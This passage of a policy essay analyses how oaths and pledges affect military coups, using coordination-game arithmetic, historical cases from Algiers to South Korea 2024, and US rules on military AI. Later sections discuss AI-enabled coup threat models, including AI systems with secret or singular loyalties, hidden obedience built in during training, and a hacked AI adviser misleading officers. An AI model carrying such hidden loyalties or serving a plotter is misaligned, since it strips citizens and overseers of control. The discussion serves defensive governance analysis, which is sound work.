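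Other features would reduce the personal risk. The form for changing a setting could require a written authorisation every time, which would make asking for one routine. If the system automatically reported each hold to the inspector general and the legislature's defence committee, the technician wouldn't have to decide whether to report his own colonel. A lawyer outside the colonel's command should be available at any hour, since an operator who has only 30 minutes cannot wait for the office to open.

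The protection also has to last beyond that night. A commander could wait three months and then give the technician a poor evaluation or, if the technician is a contractor, ask the company to move him elsewhere. The statute could require the commander or company to justify any such step taken in the next two years to an outside reviewer, and let the technician take the case to a civilian court. It should also protect him if he was reasonably mistaken, because otherwise operators will hold a change only when they are certain.

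## How individual refusals add up during an attempted coup

A coup normally needs many units to help, or at least to do nothing, so a single refusal rarely decides it. Each officer's choice depends largely on what he expects the others to do.

### Coups as coordination games

In his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compares a coup to a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Officers fear ending up on the losing side and don't want to start a fight within their own army, so they tend to back whichever side they expect their colleagues to back, even if they dislike it. Earlier writers had compared a coup to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or to an election, which the more popular side wins.

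Singh interviewed many Ghanaian officers who had lived through coups. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, and cited their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Some may have described their choice as prudence only afterwards, but Singh's theory also explains why plotters are so keen to capture radio and television stations. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters claim to be in control before they are, because commanders who believe the claim will support them and so make it true.

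Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if it displaced the government for at least a week, as Anderson (2016) explains in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. The success rate depended heavily on the plotters' rank, according to figures in Hale (2018), *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*:

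| Leaders of the coup | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Top of the hierarchy, usually generals | Almost 70% |
| Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | Just over 40% |
| Captains and below, including enlisted soldiers | Under 30% |

Singh's explanation is that generals can more easily convince everyone that the army is behind them. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may also simply command more force. Newer data show a similar pattern but don't settle the cause. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, sorted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leading officers belonged to the political elite. Officers in the elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and those outside it 29%.

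Critics think Singh gives too little weight to loyalty and belief. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In one of them, a 1967 attempt, the plotters controlled the broadcasts, but officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks this case shows that loyalty can matter more than coordination.

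Orbach also cites Turkey in 2016, where plotters seized a television station, announced their takeover and still failed. Singh argues they failed because they had a newscaster read an anonymous statement and left another channel on the air, which President Erdoğan used to address the country. That is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to test if its defenders can blame every failed coup on a poor message.

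### How a pledge changes an officer's decision

Suppose an officer must decide whether to join a coup. If he joins, he gains b if the coup succeeds and loses c if it fails. If he stays out and the coup succeeds, he loses d, because the new rulers will distrust him. If he stays out and it fails, he neither gains nor loses anything.

Let p be the chance of success as he sees it. Joining is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and staying out is worth −pd. He therefore joins when

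p > c / (b + c + d)

With the illustrative values b = 2, c = 6 and d = 2, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses the same payoffs but omits d. Omitting it here would raise the threshold to 6/8, or 0.75, so the fear of having stayed out of a successful coup makes this officer more willing to join.

Now suppose he has pledged not to move forces without civilian authorisation, and that guilt and shame from breaking the pledge would make him worse off by 2 whichever side wins. The threshold rises from 0.6 to (6 + 2)/10, or 0.8. If officers estimated p from Singh's success rates, the pledge would keep an officer from joining a generals' coup, for which p is almost 0.7. He would not join a coup led by colonels even without the pledge.

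The pledge is less effective if an officer who breaks it feels guilty only when the coup fails. This might happen because a successful junta would call him a patriot. The pledge would then add 2 only to c, and the threshold would be 8/12, or about 0.67. Legal punishment has the same weakness, since courts can rarely punish plotters who win.

A pledge taken in public can also change what other people expect of the officer who took it. It can create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An officer who watches his colleagues take the pledge, and knows they have watched him, may think each of them less likely to join a coup. A signature in a personnel file can't have this effect, because the others don't know about it. Singh makes a similar point about Twitter, which he says spreads information widely but "privately".

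Small changes in these expectations can have large effects. Suppose the coup needs at least seven of ten other commanders to join. Our officer thinks each has an 80% chance of joining, independently of the rest, so he puts the coup's chance of success at 88%. If a public pledge lowers his estimate for each commander to 70%, his estimate of the coup's chance of success falls to 65%. These figures are also illustrative.

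| Pledge | Chance of success, as he sees it | His threshold | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 60% | Joins |
| Private | 88% | 80% | Joins |
| Public | 65% | 80% | Stays out |

Neither his guilt nor his lower opinion of the coup's chances would have been enough on its own to keep him out. The effect can also compound. If he realises that the other commanders are reasoning as he is, he should again lower his estimate of how likely each of them is to take part. If that estimate falls to 60% each, the coup has a 38% chance of success, and even an officer who had never taken the pledge would stay out.

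Real commanders hear the same broadcasts and rumours, so their decisions aren't independent, and their expectations can all shift within an hour, in either direction. A public pledge changes nobody's expectations if the whole army regards it as an empty ceremony. The honesty experiments are somewhat encouraging, because players coordinated better when all had signed an oath, but Baker and colleagues note that laboratory tests have given only limited support to this kind of coordination model. In their model, expectations, and therefore pledges, matter only when a government is neither too strong for any coup to succeed nor too weak to survive one.

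### Algiers, 1961

In April 1961, four retired French generals led by Maurice Challe used paratroopers to seize Algiers overnight, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many senior officers elsewhere in Algeria waited without committing to either side, much as Singh's theory would predict.

On the second evening of the 1961 Algiers coup attempt, de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in his general's uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the plotters' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many stopped cooperating. Some refused to move, others disabled vehicles, and air crews flew transport planes to France, where the plotters couldn't use them. General Maurice Challe, one of the coup's leaders, surrendered within five days of taking Algiers.

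The broadcast probably mattered most, because conscripts heard the same instruction at the same moment and each man knew that those around him had heard it too. It succeeded partly because the instruction suited them anyway. Most wanted to go home and had little wish to risk their lives for French Algeria.

The plotters made the most prominent appeal to an oath in the affair. Challe announced that he had come to keep the army's oath to hold Algeria, so that its dead would not have died for nothing.

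### Spain, 1981

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards stormed the lower house of the Spanish parliament and took its members hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets of Valencia. The plotters led other officers to believe that King Juan Carlos supported them.

The king spent the evening telephoning regional commanders to tell them that he did not support the coup. After one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the defence of the constitution. Singh says the king defeated the coup with this broadcast. The telephone calls must deserve some credit, because most commanders had already kept their troops in barracks for more than six hours. But each call reached only one commander, who couldn't be sure what the king had told the rest. After the broadcast, every commander knew that all the others had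 heard the same order. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn.

Personal loyalty mattered more here than Singh's theory suggests. General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, reportedly told the defence minister afterwards that he had stopped the coup because the king ordered him to, and that he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered that instead. Such obedience protected Spanish democracy only because the king opposed the coup.

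Orbach describes a similar case in Japan in February 1936, when more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, but support for the rebels disappeared once the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In both countries, one man's orders could coordinate the army because its officers already believed they owed him obedience.

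### Moscow, 1991

In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. The group included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and Rabinowitz writes that all the high-ranking officers supported the coup. By Singh's figures, the coup should have had a good chance of succeeding.

The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union failed within three days. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who opposed them from the parliament building in Moscow. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Although much of this was false, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off an attack on the parliament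 at the last moment.

Some commanders also balked at assaulting the building because crowds surrounded it and many civilians would have died. This reluctance is hard to separate from the fear of losing, because each sign of hesitation made the rumours of desertion more believable.

Both sides appealed to duty. Yeltsin reminded soldiers that they had sworn an oath to their people and must not turn their weapons on them. The plotters claimed to be acting constitutionally because Gorbachev was too ill to govern. A soldier who wanted to keep his oath first had to work out which side was telling the truth.

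If Singh is right, the plotters gave up because they expected refusals, most of which hadn't happened. A public pledge could therefore deter a coup even if many of the people who took it would break it, as long as the plotters didn't know this. Conversely, a hundred officers who were each determined to keep a pledge could still give way if each thought the other ninety-nine would break it.

### South Korea, 2024

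President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. This was a self-coup, an attempt by a sitting leader to escape the limits on his office. Singh defines a coup attempt as an attempt to overthrow the government, so his success rates are a poor guide to self-coups.

A president who survives a self-coup can also punish the officers who refused to help. If that raises d from 2 to 6 in the earlier example, the threshold for joining falls from 0.6 to 6/14, or about 0.43.

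Yoon's attempt failed in about six hours. Enough lawmakers got into the Assembly building to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the troops withdrew. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their tasks passively.

Confusion and some officers' judgement both helped to hinder the attempted coup. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he had told the troops following him not to cross a bridge on the way there. An officer responsible for Seoul's airspace said that he had withheld clearance from the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him their purpose. This delayed them by roughly 40 minutes. Like the technician who asks for an authorisation number, he applied an ordinary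 rule and did not have to decide whether the president was breaking the constitution.

The best-known testimony is about unclear or improper orders rather than oaths, so it offers little direct evidence that an oath made the difference. Television also carried the vote live, so soldiers and commanders could see that the Assembly had rejected martial law and that everyone else had seen it too.

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The court held that using martial law to paralyse a constitutional body is insurrection (KBS World, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection in Martial Law*). The judges said that sending the military to the Assembly was the core of the case (The Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026). The court sentenced the former defence minister, Kim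 Yong-hyun, to 30 years.

In a separate case, an appeals court ruled in April 2026 that public officials have no duty to follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). The ruling concerned a press secretary whom Yoon had told to draft false guidance for journalists, but an officer could cite the same principle. The Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in July (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon in first martial*, 2026).

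These judgments raise c, the penalty for joining a failed coup. They may not deter a determined president. Judges in the same courtroom had already sentenced an earlier president, Chun Doo-hwan, to death for insurrection in 1996, though the sentence was reduced to life in prison on appeal. The judgments are more likely to influence the officers a president would need, who now know how the defence minister was punished.

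Another case, over drone flights into North Korea, is closer to the use of military AI. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced Yoon's prison sentence in that case from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the flights were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law.

A soldier outside the Assembly could see lawmakers climbing over the fence, but a drone operator might have seen only a flight plan for a mission against a hostile neighbour, and he could not have learned the mission's purpose from any public vote. Flying drones also takes far fewer people than sealing off a parliament, so the plotters had fewer to persuade.

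### Plotters who swear oaths

Plotters can use a pledge to keep their group together. Suppose a group of officers swears to act as one, and guilt would now make staying out worse by 2 for each member, whichever side wins. In the earlier example, the threshold for joining falls from 0.6 to (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If each has watched the others swear, he will also think they are more likely to take part. An officer who has made both this promise and the pledge to civilian authorities is back at 0.6, because the two cancel out.

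Plotters often believe, or at least say, that they are the loyal ones. Hélie de Saint Marc, who led the paratroopers into Algiers, told his judges that one may ask a soldier to die but not to break his word or perjure himself. The Japanese rebels of 1936 professed loyalty to the emperor and said they wanted only to replace his treacherous advisers. Turkey's plotters in 2016 declared that they would restore constitutional order, human rights and the rule of law, according to the CDA Institute's *Vimy Paper 37* (2022). Albrecht and colleagues cite Nancy Bermeo's finding that coups whose leaders promise to defend democracy rarely lead to it.

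A pledge "to defend the constitution" could make a coup easier. Officers who think an elected government is destroying the constitution could treat the pledge as a reason to act, and expect everyone else who took it to join them. The pledge could also unite the officers who oppose the coup, which would split the army.

The danger of a coup is smaller if the whole force accepts that soldiers don't decide who governs. Good Authority's *Why the Turkish military still attempts coups* argues that Turkish officers had not fully accepted subordination to civilians, which led a faction to believe it could win. A public pledge could help establish that norm, but only if officers of every rank take it and the text doesn't give them a mission to rescue the state.

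A pledge can help by naming things that soldiers will not do. For example, it could say, "I will not stop members of the legislature from meeting, whoever orders me to." A soldier at the door of parliament can see whether he is keeping its members out, even when two factions both claim to be saving the constitution. The duty on changes in the worked pledge does something similar for operators. A pledge should also say where the defence ministry will publish genuine orders in a crisis, so that everyone looks in the same place and knows that the others will too.

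## What a pledge can do when AI replaces the people who could refuse

A soldier ordered to keep lawmakers out of parliament can refuse. If armed drones guard the door instead, only the people who control the drones can refuse, and there may be very few of them. A pledge works by influencing individuals, so it becomes less effective as machines take over their work.

### Three ways AI could remove the need for cooperation

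Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI that could do all these jobs would remove this dependence on people, and Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this might happen.

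The first is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one leader or office-holder. A head of state has a respectable reason to ask for this, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The robots are meant to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority, so they carry out some of his illegal orders.

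AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Davidson and his colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading AI company, particularly one that has already replaced many of its engineers with AI.

Finally, a few people could have access to AI capabilities that courts, legislatures and rivals lack. They could, for instance, develop weapons without a workforce that could report them. This is plausible because, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, and may increasingly keep them internal for competitive advantage.

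A pledge is more useful against a secret loyalty than against a singular one, because one engineer who knows about a secret loyalty can expose it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson says a company that hid a loyalty in a model would have to worry that someone might find it years later with a better test. An engineer who has pledged to preserve records makes that discovery more likely.

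A president could publicly ask for AI systems that are loyal only to the president. Davidson thinks current American law might permit robots that follow only the president's instructions, although he believes this would violate the Constitution's intent. An engineer who had promised to report wrongdoing would have nothing to reveal, because the request would already be public, and an engineer who had promised to refuse unlawful work might have no grounds for refusing, because the work might be legal.

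### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an unlawful act needs m people, each of them refuses independently with chance r, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that it goes ahead is

(1 − r)^m

Suppose also that r is 5% without a pledge and that a pledge doubles it to 10%. Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured r for people facing a real plot.

| People needed | Goes ahead, no pledge | Goes ahead, pledge | Reduction in percentage points |
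|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 13 | 51% | 25% | 26 |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 18 |
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 |

In this example, the pledge doesn't make up for the protection lost to automation. The act goes ahead 5% of the time when it depends on sixty people who have taken no pledge, and 59% of the time when it depends on five people who have taken one. To give as much protection as the original sixty, five people would each need about a 46% chance of refusing, and one person alone would need a 95% chance. Even the most effective oath in the honesty experiments had a much smaller effect than either would require.

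On these figures, a pledge makes the most difference when automation has reduced the number of people an act needs to about thirteen. With sixty people, somebody would probably have refused anyway, and with one, the pledge has only a single chance to work. Once the act needs no people, it goes ahead regardless of the pledge because nobody is left to refuse.

### Replacements, loyalists and shared mistakes

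The formula assumes that a refusal is final, but a plotter may be able to replace someone who refuses. If he has one substitute for each post, both people must refuse to block the act at that post, and the chance of that is r². Even with the pledge, the sixty-person act then goes ahead 55% of the time instead of 0.2%, and the five-person act 95% of the time instead of 59%.

Human substitutes take time to find, and each one might report the plot. An AI substitute may have neither drawback. In another Forethought scenario, officials resign over a president's plan to put loyal AI systems throughout the executive branch, but he keeps replacing staff. Their resignations may even help him, because he no longer has to dismiss them.

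Governments can replace companies too. After its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If one company's engineers refuse to work on an unlawful project, they may therefore only delay it.

A plotter can also choose people who are unlikely to refuse. If he finds loyalists who each have only a 2% chance of refusing, an act that needs five of them goes ahead 90% of the time, and one that needs sixty goes ahead 30% of the time. Five loyalists are also much easier to find than sixty. Automation therefore helps him both by reducing the number of people he needs and by letting him be more selective.

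Refusals may not be independent either, because people often rely on the same information. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the order looks legitimate and nobody refuses, while in the tenth each person has a 50% chance of refusing. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 5%, but the sixty-person act goes ahead 90% of the time. The five-person act goes ahead about as often, so the other fifty-five add almost no protection. A pledge that made everyone certain to refuse an order they recognised as unlawful would leave the figure at 90%.

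AI could make such shared mistakes more common. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI adviser used by most of the military, so that all its users hear at the same moment that a coup has broad support. A false entry in Maven could also mislead many reviewers at once, though staff with other sources might still notice it.

The assumption that one refusal is enough fits a change to an AI system that several people must approve, but not an open seizure of power. Davidson told AXRP that if 10% of military AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis, the 10% could be enough. In a partly automated force, if autonomous weapons made up the loyal 10%, a coup might succeed even if every human soldier kept a promise not to take part.

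A promise to intervene would deal with this, but plotters could exploit it, just as they could exploit a pledge to defend the constitution. A promise to follow lawful orders to resist a coup would be safer. It would not help if the head of the government was leading the coup, unless the law had already named another authority that could give those orders.

### The people who would remain

Someone still has to buy, connect, test and repair an automated force. Davidson thinks the people who handle procurement and set up the software may have more opportunity to change whom it obeys than the officers who direct it in action. At an AI company, he points to the staff who shape a model's behaviour late in training and those who test the result. A pledge for these people would need to name the acts that each of them controls:

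| Staff | A promise they could make | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Account administrators | Give nobody command of more weapons than the law allows | They may not know who uses an account |
| Integrators | Build no route for orders that avoids the approved chain of command | Each may work on only one link |
| Model trainers | Build no hidden obedience into a model, and report any request to do so | AI may take over their work |
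| Testers | Send their findings to a body outside the company | The company may restrict what they can examine |
| Maintainers | Install only versions that match the approved one | The approved version may already be compromised |
| Data-centre staff | Report large computing jobs that are missing from the official register | They may not know what a job is for |

Maintainers could check a version by its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Forethought recommends saving this fingerprint in several places immediately after training. Maintainers would then only have to compare two codes, which is as simple as the technician's check for an authorisation number.

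Forethought also recommends that several people review all the code used to develop a model, and that different human teams control different stages of the work even after AI could do all of it. These rules keep people who could refuse in the process. With r at 10%, adding four reviewers who must all approve a change that one engineer could otherwise make alone cuts the chance that an improper change goes through from 90% to 59%. The pledge lowers the figure for a single engineer by only five points. Reviewers are no safeguard if they approve everything without reading it, but a specific promise may make that less likely.

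Many of these people are contractors' staff or company engineers, who have generally sworn no oath. A ministry could require them to take a pledge before working on its systems. Swearing allegiance to a constitution would be awkward for engineers who are citizens of another country, so the pledge should cover only conduct, such as keeping logs and reporting hidden instructions.

Engineers should make the promise to a public body, because an executive who is plotting could hold them to a promise made to the company. As in a pledge for operators, no promise of secrecy should release them from the duty to report.

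The hardest gap to close is that a model company may do the crucial work on a general-purpose system before it has any military contract, when a ministry cannot impose conditions. The company would then have to adopt the pledge voluntarily, or a legislature would have to require it.

An engineer can't report a system he doesn't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies what their internal systems can do. If only three executives have that information, a thousand other employees could take the pledge and none of them would be able to report the danger.

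A democratic objection to asking engineers for such a pledge is that voters did not choose them to decide defence policy. An engineer who opposes a war could claim that his pledge required him to sabotage it. The pledge should therefore cover whether the system is honest about whom it obeys and what it records, but not whether a lawful mission is wise. Such a pledge would not hinder a minister who wants to use the system lawfully.

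### Coercion without soldiers

A pledge that covered everyone involved with military AI might still be too narrow. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Rosa Brooks (2025) argues that the study of civil-military relations rests on an outdated assumption that the military is the main institution able to subvert democracy by force. She thinks cyberattacks, AI-made disinformation and control of essential networks now give civilians comparable power to coerce.

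One of her examples is Elon Musk's Starlink satellite network, which the American military relies on for services including Army command and control. Musk prevented Ukrainian forces from using Starlink in a planned attack by declining to provide service in Crimea. A pledge by Starlink's engineers probably would not have changed this, because an owner's decision not to offer a service is usually lawful and needs few people to carry it out.

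Brooks's account of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in early 2025, is more relevant to pledges. With President Trump's backing, a small team quickly took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. Thousands of employees went on forced leave within weeks, and some senior officials lost access to their buildings and computers overnight. Brooks writes that this essentially eliminated effective internal opposition, "all without a shot fired".

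Many of those officials had sworn to defend the Constitution, but officials who are locked out of their computer systems can't block an order by refusing to carry it out. The episode is weaker evidence that their oaths failed, because courts were still considering whether the administration had acted lawfully when Brooks wrote, and some officials may have thought it had. It does show how someone planning a bypass could use control of personnel systems to lock out the people most likely to refuse before asking anyone to do anything unlawful.

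Administrators of payroll, personnel and communications systems should therefore make similar promises about access and records. Brooks's argument is a reason to extend pledges beyond the armed forces but not to drop them there, because she accepts that the American military keeps "fearsome destructive powers". She also notes that civilian control of the military does not guarantee democracy. A president who uses obedient troops against peaceful opponents still has civilian control in the narrow sense, so a pledge needs to mention legal limits as well as civilian authority.

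### Whether automation will go that far

Military systems still depend on many people. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He said this was because soldiers have to operate the weapons and because a country buys from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. He also doubts that one AI system could easily gain control of a future military made up of hundreds of different systems, with contractors and security staff looking for flaws.

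A plotter may need far fewer people than the number who work on a system. If drones can fly for two days without maintenance, a mechanic who refuses to service them will not stop a coup that lasts six hours. In the formula, m therefore includes only people whose cooperation the plotter needs before the act is complete.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a deeper reason to think people will remain. It treats AI as a prediction machine, useful only with good data and human judgement about what to do with the predictions. Both are often available in business but scarce in war. Enemies change their behaviour to defeat the system, each war differs from the last, and allies and commanders disagree about what they want. The article concludes that armed forces that use more AI will rely more on people to manage data, adapt software and settle disagreements.

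The article dates from 2023 and dismisses artificial general intelligence as science fiction, so its expectations about what AI can do carry less weight now. Its point about judgement holds up better, because more accurate predictions don't determine what a country should fight for. But a coup plotter has already decided what he wants. He also operates at home, where he may have maps of every building and records on every official, and his goal may take only a night to achieve.

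The same article predicts that AI will work well for surveillance, censorship and internal security, where institutions supply the data and rulers agree on their aims. Its argument is therefore more reassuring about foreign wars than about repression at home. A coup would still be confusing, with little past data, and a plotter's untested machines might fail at the worst moment.

A further objection is that the worst scenarios depend on AI that nobody has fielded. Forethought acknowledges that all three of its risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that two of them, singular loyalty and secret loyalty, also require governments or armed forces to deploy it widely. But a pledge loses much of its value well before machines can replace everyone, as the fall from sixty people to five shows. If armed forces wait until only five people remain, they will have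 little time to agree a text, train people to follow it and build the expectation that colleagues will keep it.

In the 2026 American campaign against Iran, AI reduced the staff work behind each strike, though people still reviewed the targets. The campaign does not show that a commander could fight without the cooperation of crews, maintainers and planners, and there is no public evidence that the software acted on commands from anyone except its authorised users. The published accounts also don't establish how many people had to cooperate in a strike, so outsiders can't estimate m.

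The earlier cut in Central Command's civilian-harm team, from ten reviewers to one, did not involve AI. If every member had to approve each strike, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing an unlawful one, a team of ten would let an unlawful strike through 60% of the time and a single reviewer 95% of the time. The cut's actual effect was probably smaller, because the team's reviews were not mandatory.

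The Pentagon's planned headquarters for unmanned forces should provide better evidence. Legislators could ask how many people must agree before a group of its weapons can act, and whether one official can replace all of those people.

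## Laws and institutions that divide control of military AI

Legislators can set by law how many people must agree before a group of armed drones acts. A law can also bind people a pledge would not cover, such as the owner of a company that makes AI models or an official who never took the pledge.

### What law adds to a pledge

In Feaver's model, a pledge deters an official only through the guilt and damage to reputation from breaking it (k). A law can raise the chance of detection (d), the chance of punishment (p) and the severity of the punishment (c).

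Suppose an official would gain 1 unit of benefit by secretly changing an AI system's limits, while punishment would be a loss of 10 units. He estimates a 20% chance of being detected and, if detected, a 30% chance of being punished, so his expected loss is 0.6. If a pledge adds 0.2 to that loss, the total is 0.8 and he still makes the change. If a law instead sends the system's logs to an outside auditor and raises the chance of detection to 50%, his expected loss is 1.5 and he leaves the limits alone, even without a pledge.

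This fails if the president wants the change and controls the investigators. If the chance of punishment drops to 5%, the expected punishment falls to 0.25. A president can also pardon people who commit federal crimes for him. A law meant to restrain a president therefore needs consequences he can't cancel, such as a court order to stop using the system or a cut in its funding.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

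The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09. Its current published text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

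A general who wanted to field a secretly reprogrammed weapon would therefore need the signatures of two civilians. The review offers much less protection against a president, who can replace all the reviewers.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so the military could use a surveillance drone to follow the president's opponents without review under this policy. Moving twelve armed drones to the account OPS-17, as in the earlier example, would probably not need new approval either, because the weapons would stay the same. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in urgent cases. Congress included a provision on the waiver policy in the fiscal 2026 defense law, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

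Only weapons that count as autonomous need the review, but Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

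### Rules that a president can rewrite

Trump gave that order in NSPM-11, a 5 June memorandum that also forbids companies to disable military AI systems without government approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that AI systems must be "steerable, controllable" and preserve clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this places accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

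When commanders must answer for their use of AI, civilian leaders know whom to question about a misuse. But the chain of command ends with the president, so it provides no way to hold him to account. Like most presidential memoranda, this one also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a citizen whom the military tracked with AI would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC is not neutral, but its complaint has some force because the memorandum can't be enforced.

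NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Presidents are entitled to change policy, and voters elect them partly to do so. But Biden's rules lasted less than two years, which shows that an executive directive does little to restrain a later president, or even the one who issued it.

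A leader can also weaken a review without abolishing it. In September 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon's lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Drones are a real threat and a deadline may be sensible, but approving requests becomes easier if officials have to justify only their rejections.

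Executive rules can still constrain subordinates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September, Pentagon policy has required human approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical software and a record of the models developers used. The policy resembles the duty on changes in the worked pledge, and the records could help an inspector trace a hidden alteration. However, the department's chief information officer issued the policy, and a successor could withdraw it.

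### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

A statute is harder to withdraw, and both chambers of Congress have considered one. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law. It would also set testing standards, prohibit some uses and create a central repository for incident reports, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

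Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the military could not use AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The ban on tracking would be the most useful against a lawless president, because his signature would not make the tracking legal. The ban on lethal force is less definite because, like the directive, it depends on the word "appropriate".

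Senator Mark Kelly, whom Hegseth had censured over the video on illegal orders, proposed the amendment that would turn the directive into law. Small Wars Journal says the amendment would in effect override NSPM-11's instruction to rewrite the policy. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole, citing its cost.

The House committee's bill would instead make the Pentagon update its policy on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The updated policy would cover target-selection software such as Maven. But the Pentagon would write the details, so a later defense secretary might be able to weaken them.

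These provisions were not yet law in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders were close to releasing a final text, but public accounts of the negotiations focused on chip exports to China and did not show whether the rules on AI weapons were still included.

If the provisions fail, the next Congress may try again. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. They could not override a presidential veto alone, because that takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes. They will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

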